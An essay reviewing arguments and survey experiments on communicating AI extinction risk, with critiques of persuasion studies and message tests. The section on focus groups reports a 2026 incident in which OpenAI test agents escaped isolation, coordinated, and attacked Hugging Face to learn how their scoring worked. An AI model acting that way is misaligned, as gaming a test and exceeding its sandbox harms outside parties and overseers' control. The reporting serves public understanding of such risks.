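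- Nobody has solved alignment, and current systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions.

Only some specialists accept these premises:

- AI systems that can do virtually everything people can do will probably arrive within about ten years.
- Once AI systems can do AI research, progress will speed up enormously.
- Systems that capable would be likely to use their abilities against people.
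- Monitoring, restricted access and other outside controls would fail against them.

The essay's authors disagree most about the first two of these premises. Three *AI 2027* authors gave middle estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, because AI systems must learn from slow experience in the real world. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side calls this its biggest disagreement with them. The *AI 2027* side expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years, after which limits that look firm today would no longer hold.

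The six-step argument from earlier mixes the two lists. Specialists broadly agree that developers train these systems, that tests leave doubt and that competition rewards speed. They disagree about whether a very capable system would in practice resist shutdown and whether people could still keep it in check. The woman at dinner has believed all six steps for so long that they probably all feel like facts to her. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to AI as Normal Technology has a section on how hard it is to understand one worldview when you're committed to another, and this applies to her as much as to her brother. He may lack a fact, such as that developers train AI systems, but if he doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development, he has taken a side in an argument between specialists.

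The two groups behind the Asterisk essay could still agree on what to do. Both want independent audits and oppose letting current AI systems control nuclear weapons or make decisions for governments.

### Listeners who do lack facts

People who favour explaining or warning have a good reply to this, based partly on the Cumbrian case. The farmers there were angry partly because experts had told them too little. They asked officials for pre-Chernobyl measurements of caesium on the hilltops and never got them. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the caesium would last and had said so to the government, which ignored them. If one of them had visited a farm that summer and listened carefully to the farmer's views without sharing what he knew, the farmer would have gone on buying feed for lambs he couldn't sell.

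*Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical Times Higher Education review of a later book that includes Wynne's study, says it is hardly surprising that the book found local people had great difficulty understanding the science and rarely knew where to get reliable information. That can be true even though the scientists were wrong about the soil. Gaps in knowledge are also common among AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, though worried people may be the ones who read about it.

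So respect for a listener is no reason to keep quiet about a danger. The criticism of the deficit model is better taken as advice to find out whether a doubt comes from a missing fact, distrust of the source or a real disagreement, since information will resolve only the first kind of doubt.

### A conversation in which both can be wrong

In the earlier conversation, the woman asked her brother good questions, but she asked them to find out what he was missing, and nothing he said could have changed her mind. Listening can also be a persuasion technique, and campaigners have tested it as one in field experiments. For a dialogue, she also has to treat her own view as open to correction.

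Suppose a woman is talking about AI safety with her father, who ran maintenance at a chemical works for thirty years. When he smiles and mentions *The Terminator*, she asks what would worry him if the owners put an AI agent in charge of the plant. He says he never understood half the chemistry there, but a relief valve kept people safe by opening at a set pressure, whatever the control room thought was happening.

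She had been telling people that nothing would help until researchers solved alignment. She admits this was too strong, at least for the systems companies sell today, and that limits on what a system can do might help even if nobody understands it. Both groups in the joint essay want such controls. But she says steam doesn't look for another way out, and she thinks a system much cleverer than his engineers might. He asks how she knows anyone will build one, and she says she doesn't. People who study this disagree, and her own guess is about one chance in ten that it ends in catastrophe.

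He thinks that's far too high. Then he tells her that the valves at his works were fine, but a manager once had one wired shut because production was behind. She has read a lot about competition between AI companies but has never thought to ask her father about it.

A father may discuss AI with his daughter over dinner and be no more worried about it afterward. If he has learned what she thinks and she has dropped a claim she couldn't defend, a supporter of dialogue wouldn't call the conversation a failure. Someone who believes that governments have only a few years to act might disagree.

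## Does hearing the argument change people's minds?

Whether people explain the argument step by step, state the danger at once or start from present-day worries, they hope to change listeners' minds. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether they do, mostly in small studies. Several of these researchers openly want the public to worry more. Nearly all of the researchers measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was or how concerned they felt, and they learned much less about what people had understood.

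Studies from before 2025 are early evidence, because fewer people had heard of AI risk then. A typical reader of an article about it in 2022 was probably meeting the idea for the first time, which is less true now. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, has asked Americans several times since December 2022 to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. In its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share who named AI rises from 7% in the first survey to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory admits that some participants don't take its questions seriously and that the 34% means little by itself, but the rise is easier to believe because the question stayed the same.

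### Asking people whether they changed

The most impressive result comes from a pilot study that Noah Wilson ran after finding it hard to convince his friends and family that the danger was real. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short readings about AI risk, which took about three minutes on average, and then asked how it had affected their concern. 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who said they were much more concerned. Wilson recruited 80 of the participants through Prolific, but the other 20 were his own friends and family, who may have wanted to please him.

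Wilson asked only after the reading. To answer accurately, people had to work out how concerned they were now, remember how concerned they had been three minutes earlier, and compare the two. Many people skip this and answer an easier question. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) gives the example of a 2017 Alabama poll that asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him. In that poll, 29% said "more likely". It's hard to believe that so many voters liked Moore better because of the allegations. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway. Similarly, someone who has worried about AI for years might tick "more concerned" because it's the closest available answer to "I'm worried".

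Memory can also cause the opposite error. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were, so some people who changed their minds will report that they didn't.

Graham and Coppock compared people's answers to questions about change with the results of randomised experiments on the same information. The answers gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons. Asking people for their present opinion, and then for the opinion they would have held without the information, gave the wrong direction in only 3 of 20. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* confirms both counts from the original data. Most of the examples came from party politics, where people are eager to show which side they are on, so Wilson's question may have misled him less. But we can't tell from his 79% how many people changed their minds.

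Wilson also describes the effect of the readings on concern as moderate, but he bases this on a statistic calculated from the differences between the four readings. That statistic would be zero if all four had raised everyone's concern by the same large amount.

### Asking the same question twice

The biostatistician Thomas Lumley (2022) advises that it is much better to repeat a question than to ask people whether their opinion has changed. A study with a pre-post design asks the same people the same questions before and after they see something.

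The Existential Risk Observatory used this design in December 2022 with 500 American and Dutch adults. Each saw one news article or video, such as a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's warnings or a 500-word case for concern from the news site Vox. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% on average beforehand and 20.3% afterwards. The group repeated the study in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven media items. Its *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the average estimate rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and average concern by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

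The Observatory's other measure probably overstates how effective the media items were. Participants listed three possible causes of human extinction before and after, and the researchers counted them as more aware if AI appeared for the first time or moved up the list. In the first study, 40% counted as more aware. But anyone who has just spent several minutes reading about AI and extinction will have AI in mind when asked what might cause extinction. The scoring also had no category for people who moved AI down the list, so careless reordering could only raise the count.

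The probability estimates are more informative, but some of the rise could have come from the survey itself. People who answer the same question before and after reading a frightening article can guess which answer the researchers want. Others may repeat their first number to avoid seeming inconsistent, which would hide a real change. To find out how much of the rise came from the articles, the Observatory would have needed a second group that answered the same questions twice but read about something else in between.

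A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary also warned against drawing conclusions from Prolific without adjusting for who uses it. Its users are unusually liberal and educated, and the commenter said 74% of them voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The same applies to most of Wilson's readers.

### A comparison text about music

AI Impacts did include such a comparison in a 2024 poll of about 570 Americans on the ten arguments from its list, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave the estimate again. Some people received an eleventh text. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the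 text was only about how AI might contribute a lot to making music.

In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose about 1.3 percentage points, from around 24%. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. Some of the changes were probably accidental. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, and AI Impacts points out that it's hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice.

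People rated the text about AI and music the third most compelling of the eleven, even though it gave no reason to expect a catastrophe. One reader of the LessWrong version of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* had a good explanation: the text was a fine argument that AI will contribute to music, and people may have rated it as that. If so, the ratings measure how reasonable people found a text, not whether it persuaded them that AI is dangerous.

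The explanation doesn't cover the probability estimates. Eight of the ten real arguments raised those estimates more than the music text did, and two did worse. This is weak evidence that people responded to the reasoning, because only about 45 people read each text and a handful of them could have changed the order.

In its first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. The sample is very small, but a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries. In later polls, AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose on average.

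The woman at dinner can't keep her brother from encountering counterarguments. He will raise several himself or find Yann LeCun's online. One reader suggested that AI Impacts follow each counterargument with a reply, which is closer to a conversation, but nobody has tried this in a poll.

The argument that experts are worried did worst of all, although people who warn about AI constantly use it in public. Readers soon noticed a likely reason, which is that the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on human extinction. The median participant had started at 11%, so at least half had just learned that experts were less worried than they were, and it made sense for them to lower their estimates. AI Impacts was looking for arguments that raise estimates and had to count these responses as failures, but the participants may have understood the text.

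Naming famous people without a number has also had mixed results. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Most participants hadn't heard about this, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the difference.

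The strongest study design assigns people at random to hear the argument or not. If the groups are large, they will be alike in nearly every other way, so any difference in their answers afterwards probably comes from what they heard. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three such experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 people in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. This is the best evidence that hearing about the danger raises concern on average. Clearer Thinking's much smaller experiment found no clear rise, but the two results don't conflict, because experiments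 with thousands of people can detect very small effects that smaller ones can miss.

### An evening at Harvard

Most of these participants spent a few minutes alone with a screen. On 11 March 2026 an audience at Harvard spent about an hour hearing the argument from Nate Soares, one of its best-known advocates. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's objections was that language models might be better able than other kinds of AI to grasp what people value, because they learn from human writing.

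Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 89 of about 180 attendees completed a survey both before and after. The question was how likely future AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 went up, 6 went down and 54 stayed in the same range of probabilities. Those who had heard least about the subject moved most:

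| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all, and went up.)

Nine newcomers went up and none went down, which would happen about once in 500 times if each direction were equally likely, so the change is unlikely to be all noise. It's much less clear what caused it, or whether other people would respond the same way.

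These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, they put the danger at about even odds, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Newcomers started at about the same level as the rest of the audience. The brother at dinner, who doubts that a chatbot could do much damage, probably wouldn't have come. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the average rise is too high.

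The Harvard event also had no control group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard someone argue that something is dangerous may feel pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously. A similar audience might have moved several points the other way after listening to LeCun for an hour. We could learn more from the Harvard result if someone had also held that event for comparison.

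Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known about the subject beforehand. People who felt they had learned a lot might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than people who heard nothing new. This could produce part of the pattern in the table, and asking people as they arrived would easily have avoided it.

Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin, his co-author on the study, moderated the event. They describe their methods clearly and list many of the limitations, so there is no reason to doubt their figures, but they interpret them more generously than they need to. For example, people became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally be the effect of listening to a confident speaker for an hour.

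The ten self-described experts are too few to support any conclusion. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the objections raised in the conversation, which is plausible, but only two of the ten changed their answer.

### Readers who already work on AI

Field tried to change the minds of a larger group of specialists in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The 111 participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after a reading that took less than five minutes. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of why alignment is hard, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a magazine article about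 AI that didn't mention existential risk.

Agreement shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to rule out chance, and people responded to the magazine article much as they did to the warnings. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Field thinks experts hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them. That may be right, but specialists also have no particular reason to change their minds after spending five minutes reading an argument they already know.

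The result is also weak evidence against Field's view that experts doubt the danger largely because they don't know the research. If that were the only reason, some of them should have changed their minds after reading Russell. The link Field found between familiarity and concern was also uneven. Of the experts who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the link was weak for the general statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, where how well experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

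### Why the results differ

Three of the studies produced average probabilities that look comparable:

| What people heard | Who they were | What they estimated | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article or video, 2022 | 500 Americans and Dutch people on Prolific | Extinction from AI within a century | 13.5% | +6.8 points |
| One short argument, 2024 | 500 Americans | Extinction or disempowerment if people develop very advanced AI | about 24% | +1.3 points |
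| An hour-long event, 2026 | 89 people at Harvard | Extinction or disempowerment if companies go largely unimpeded | 50.5% | +6.4 points |

People's starting estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Someone could answer 5% to the first question and 30% to the third without contradicting themselves, because the third assumes that nobody steps in. The answer format also matters. AI Impacts got much lower estimates when people clicked a button for a range than when they typed a number or used a slider, probably because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made small answers seem normal.

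Prior knowledge explains some of the differences. At Harvard, newcomers changed their views most, while Field's specialists hardly changed theirs. But the ordinary Americans polled by AI Impacts, most of whom presumably knew little about the subject, changed their views much less than the Harvard newcomers did. So being new to the argument isn't enough to explain the change at Harvard, where people had also come because they wanted to hear it.

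Length probably matters less than one might expect. The Observatory found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more, though a Washington Post article raised it much less than a Salon article of similar length. The short texts from AI Impacts also produced the smallest change. But an hour with Soares raised estimates by no more than a single news item had in 2022. His audience started with much higher estimates, though, and someone who already says 90% has little room to go up.

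Trust in the source may explain part of the gap between the articles and AI Impacts' anonymous paragraphs. More than 80% of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with just under 60% for Fox News, and the Fox items raised awareness less. The probability estimates fit this explanation less well, since a Fox video raised them by about 8 points and one of the two Time articles by only about 4. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's study of 1,200 Americans, the message's credibility was one of the two main things that made people see AI as risky.

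The effect of having a speaker in the room is harder to judge, because no study compared the same argument with and without one. Two results suggest that a speaker may matter when people hear counterarguments. When AI Impacts printed objections under its arguments, most people whose views shifted became less worried. When Kestin raised objections for 35 minutes at Harvard, most people whose views shifted became *more* worried. One possible reason is that Soares was there to answer each objection as Kestin raised it. If so, the LessWrong guide is right that it helps to know the subject well enough to answer whatever comes up. But the two audiences were so different that this is only a guess.

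In the main AI Impacts poll, 65% of people kept their answer, and at Harvard 61% did. People at Harvard chose from broad ranges, so some must have changed their estimate without changing their answer, and a finer scale would have given a lower figure. Still, a speaker who explains AI risk once, even very well, can expect most listeners to leave with roughly the estimate they brought.

### Months later

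None of the studies so far followed up with participants. Kestin and Soares asked their questions as the event ended, and the Existential Risk Observatory asked as soon as people had finished reading. The Observatory notes that in earlier research about half of a measured effect tends to last. If that held here, the 6.8-point rise would shrink to about 3.4 points, but the earlier research was about other messages.

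In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, including the alignment problem and the reasons a system might have to gain resources or avoid shutdown. Gates wrote to them again five to six months later. In *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% report that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied, which is an unusually high share. Weak evidence also suggests that the effect lasted more often among those who were new to the subject, in line with the Harvard result.

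But Gates's follow-up has the same fault as Wilson's pilot. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* gives the wording as "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", a yes-or-no question. Researchers had to remember what they had believed half a year earlier. The yes-or-no answers also didn't show the direction of the effect, so someone who had thought it over and decided the whole worry was confused could truthfully answer yes.

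### Concern is not understanding

Suppose the aunt and the brother from the family dinner took part in one of these studies. The aunt reads about AI systems that escape human control, but pictures fraudsters with better cloned voices, and raises her estimate from 10% to 30%. The brother learns for the first time that some AI systems can act on their own, thinks about how a company might restrict what they are allowed to do, and lowers his estimate from 20% to 10%. The researchers would count the aunt as a success and the brother as a failure, even though only he followed the argument.

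A text can also score well on measures of concern while misinforming people. One of Wilson's readings describes AI systems as interpreting goals literally, like the genie in the lamp. A commenter found the same mistake in the Facebook draft. Another of Wilson's readings includes the claim that people who know more about AI are generally more worried about catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with surveys in which experts were more optimistic than the public. Readers who believed either claim would have come away with a false idea, and Wilson would have recorded any extra worry as a good result.

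None of the studies tested whether participants could explain the argument afterwards. AI Impacts came closest by asking "Do you understand this argument?", but people are poor judges of their own understanding. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, commenting that most people expect AI to be good for future technology. It's hard to tell from this what they thought the argument was. Field asked experts how well they knew certain ideas, but only before the reading, and didn't check their answers.

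A proper test wouldn't be difficult. After the reading, researchers could describe an AI system that schedules hospital operations and ask people why it might try to stop someone from switching it off. A person who has understood the argument could say that it can't finish the schedule once it's off. Someone who has only picked up the argument's tone might say that it has become angry or evil. People who don't know who read what could mark the answers. The researchers could then compare them with answers from a group that read about music, and ask again a month later.

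A first study would not need new participants. AI Impacts has published everything its participants wrote about the arguments they read, and a researcher could use those comments to count how many people were able to state the argument, even roughly.

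## Which opening works best?

The woman at dinner has to say something first, and a campaign group has to put something on its poster, even if most listeners leave with roughly the estimate they brought. Researchers have compared messages about extinction with messages about unemployment, warnings from company heads with a news story, and frightening articles with hopeful ones. They also measured success differently. Some asked which message would get people to sign a petition, while others asked how high people thought the risk was or whether they wanted the government to regulate AI. A message could easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

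### Eighteen messages about AI

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, existential risk, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and the worst.

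Pollsters call this technique maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. When people rate messages from 1 to 5, many give nearly everything a 4 or 5, and some give higher marks than others whatever they read. Asking people to choose the best and worst messages avoids both problems.

Suppose we count how often people picked a message. With 1,063 people seeing 60 messages each (repeats included), each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. If people picked one of them as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, its score on a simple best-minus-worst measure would be:

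(1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540 ≈ +0.17

A message that people always picked as best would score +1, and one they always picked as worst would score −1. If everyone chose at random, each message would be best and worst about 885 times each, and would score about zero. Trippenbach's group doesn't give its formula, which may have been more elaborate, but it also takes a score of zero to mean that people picked a message as best and worst about equally often.

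Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst, and existential risk had the lowest score of all. The paper's abstract says that this was true across all demographics, but in the detailed results existential risk was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

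The test used by Trippenbach and colleagues can't show what they conclude from it, that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Respondents chose one best and one worst message in each question, so the simple scores of all 18 messages add up to about zero, and one of the six themes has to come last even if people find all of them moving. A message about extinction could have persuaded many people to sign a petition and still have ranked below messages about jobs that persuaded more. The messages about jobs could also have ranked higher without persuading anyone to act, because respondents only said what would make them likely to act and weren't given a petition to sign.

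Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. Three different messages about extinction might have scored better or worse.

The format probably also favoured some themes. Everyone already knows what it means to lose a job, so a single line is enough. Existential risk from AI is the theme that needs the most explanation, and a single line has no room for it. The result for weapons of mass destruction fits this. Those messages remind people of mass death too, so if people mainly avoid thoughts of dying, as Trippenbach's group suspects, they should have avoided these as well. Yet they did better than the messages about extinction. One possible reason is that people can picture what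 a bomb does, but not how an AI system could kill everyone. (The researchers themselves think worries about global security raised the score.)

The survey is fairly good evidence that a campaign with one line to win signatures should start with jobs or children. It offers little guidance for a conversation, in which the speaker has more than one line and knows who is listening. Even within the survey, responses varied by group. People aged 65 and over responded most to children and jobs, those aged 25 to 34 to inequality, and Trump voters were among the few groups that responded to weapons of mass destruction. The aunt who worries about her grandson's chatbot is therefore a fairly typical listener, but her niece already knew what worried her. A message can also do well in the survey without informing anyone. Someone who signs a petition because AI might take her job may still think that a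 chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

### A news story instead of famous names

Engagious ran focus groups on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants heard a whole script instead of single lines, and turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about it.

Its script started with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then introduced catastrophic risks and ended with six policies. For example, the government would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and be able to turn their systems off in a crisis.

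In July the script supported its claims about catastrophe with the company heads' warnings that failed to convince conservatives. In August it used the story of the attack on Hugging Face instead.

The attack happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which was not part of their task. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

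METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. The investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

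Few real events illustrate as much of the argument for AI risk as this one. The agents pursued a goal, a passing score, in ways their developers had not intended. Afterwards, people needed other AI systems to help work out what had happened.

The story worked on both conservatives and liberals. The last session took place six days before METR published its report, so the participants must have heard an earlier account of the attack.

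The other changes to the script may have helped too. The July script claimed that AI is making people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves. The August script said that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction or Hollywood, which may have made the speaker seem more reasonable. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, and AI was in the news during the roughly two weeks between the rounds. Engagious also doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research. It tested an optimistic script about AI as well, but describes that script as full of weak arguments, so the warnings did not face much competition.

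The focus groups are therefore a useful source of ideas but a poor basis for measuring how much the story helped. Engagious had expected starting with present-day concerns to work, but the groups can't show that it works best, because the script started that way in both rounds. The difference between rounds was in the evidence for the later claim. A blunt speaker could mention Hugging Face in her second sentence, and someone who prefers to explain the background could use that example to show what an AI agent is. The example is least helpful to a speaker who relies on quoting famous people, at least with conservatives.

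After hearing about the Hugging Face incident, people in the groups started to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Maximum Overdrive*. Engagious thinks these films gave them a familiar reference point, as *KISS AI Safety* would predict. But in *Maximum Overdrive*, trucks and vending machines start killing people when the Earth passes through a comet's tail. Someone who sees the incident this way is alarmed about a real event but has the wrong explanation for it. The woman at dinner could quickly correct this by telling her brother that the agents were trying to pass a test, that many of them had a test nobody could pass, and that they broke into another company to find out how it was marked.

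In Engagious's first round, people supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For campaigners who only want better laws, this may matter more than the story, because they could leave out extinction and lose little, at least with these listeners. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. A speaker can discuss these objections, and people raised them only after hearing the policy proposals.

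### Fear, hope and something to do

Engagious varied what people heard about the danger, while Johanna, in the Oxford master's study mentioned earlier, tested the effect of tone. She randomly assigned her 1,200 participants to a comparison group or to one of three articles. All three said that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe, either because people misuse it or it gets out of control. The first described only the risks, the second emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

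The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the frightening article's readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the comparison group, and they were a third as likely to choose 1. Readers found this article less credible than the others, and its effect would probably have been larger if they had trusted it more.

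Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Readers of all three articles were more likely than the comparison group to want a federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The claim in an automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that hope creates greater support for regulation therefore overstates the result. The frightening article was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them within six months.

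Johanna also found that people supported regulation more if they thought it would work, and that this belief seemed to matter even more than fear. This is sensible and fits the objection that the four-sentence pitch gives the listener nothing to do. But she randomly assigned the articles, not people's beliefs or fears. Someone who already liked regulation would probably also say that it works, so the belief may be partly a result of the support. Similarly, people who already worried about AI were more likely to feel afraid as they read.

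She acknowledges that this was her first study of this kind, that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that she had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory added that she had used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles might explain the results. Lightspeed Grants helped fund the study.

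Every article mentioned catastrophe, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to mention it or to start with jobs. It does give some support for stating the danger plainly, since doing so did not put readers off regulation, even when the article offered little comfort. The woman at dinner can also tell her family that governments could agree on limits. That may leave them less frightened, but the study gives no reason to think they would be less willing to support a law.

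### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

Plain warnings could be effective and still do damage. People who work on bias, misinformation or job losses often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. If they are right, opening with extinction makes it harder for others to get people to listen to concerns about those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi designed the three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* to test this complaint. Between February and June 2024, they randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

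The table shows how ratings changed among people who read about existential risk, compared with people who read nothing.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
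| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to look like real effects by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter standard. Only three changes in the table meet it, which are the two in the first row and the rise of 0.18 in the second. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42, narrowly misses the standard. The third and largest study found no such fall. In the first study, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms too.

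A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is modest, equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point while the rest stay where they were. The question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given harm. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixes capability with likelihood, since a person can believe that AI could do something without expecting it to happen. Their third study asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately, but the clearest effect was still on capability.

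People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This supports starting with present-day concerns, because the speaker and the listener already agree that those harms are real. But people rated the impact of both kinds of harm as about equally significant, which is strange if they had really imagined human extinction. Perhaps they gave a high number to anything serious. Or "catastrophe" may have been an abstract word to many of them, and five headlines would not have made it much more concrete.

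The researchers' own sympathies make the main result easier to trust. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong essay by someone who takes existential risk seriously, complains that Hoes announced the paper with a phrase about "sci-fi doom". It points out that someone who talks like that is unlikely to have hoped to clear warnings about existential risk of blame. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or" and that people need to understand both kinds of risk.

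The experiments measured what individuals think just after reading, not what institutions do. A ministry with a fixed budget may have to choose between employing someone to study hiring software and someone to study loss of control. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* leaves open whether a focus on existential risk takes funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present harms. For a conversation at home, though, Hoes and Gilardi largely answer the complaint, since the aunt will probably still worry about cloned voices after her niece mentions extinction.

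### An article about everyday risks

Hoes and Gilardi used headlines, but another American experiment, in May 2024, used whole articles and did not treat extinction as a separate theme. Its roughly 3,000 participants first read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read an article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks for jobs, health care, public safety and education. The risks included students no longer learning to write and spending more time with devices than with teachers.

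On a seven-point scale, people who read about these risks rated AI's effects on everyday life 0.80 points lower than people who saw only the definition. The article on benefits raised the ratings by 0.40 points. Reading about risks increased support for federal regulation of AI by only 0.21 points, and reading about benefits did not change it.

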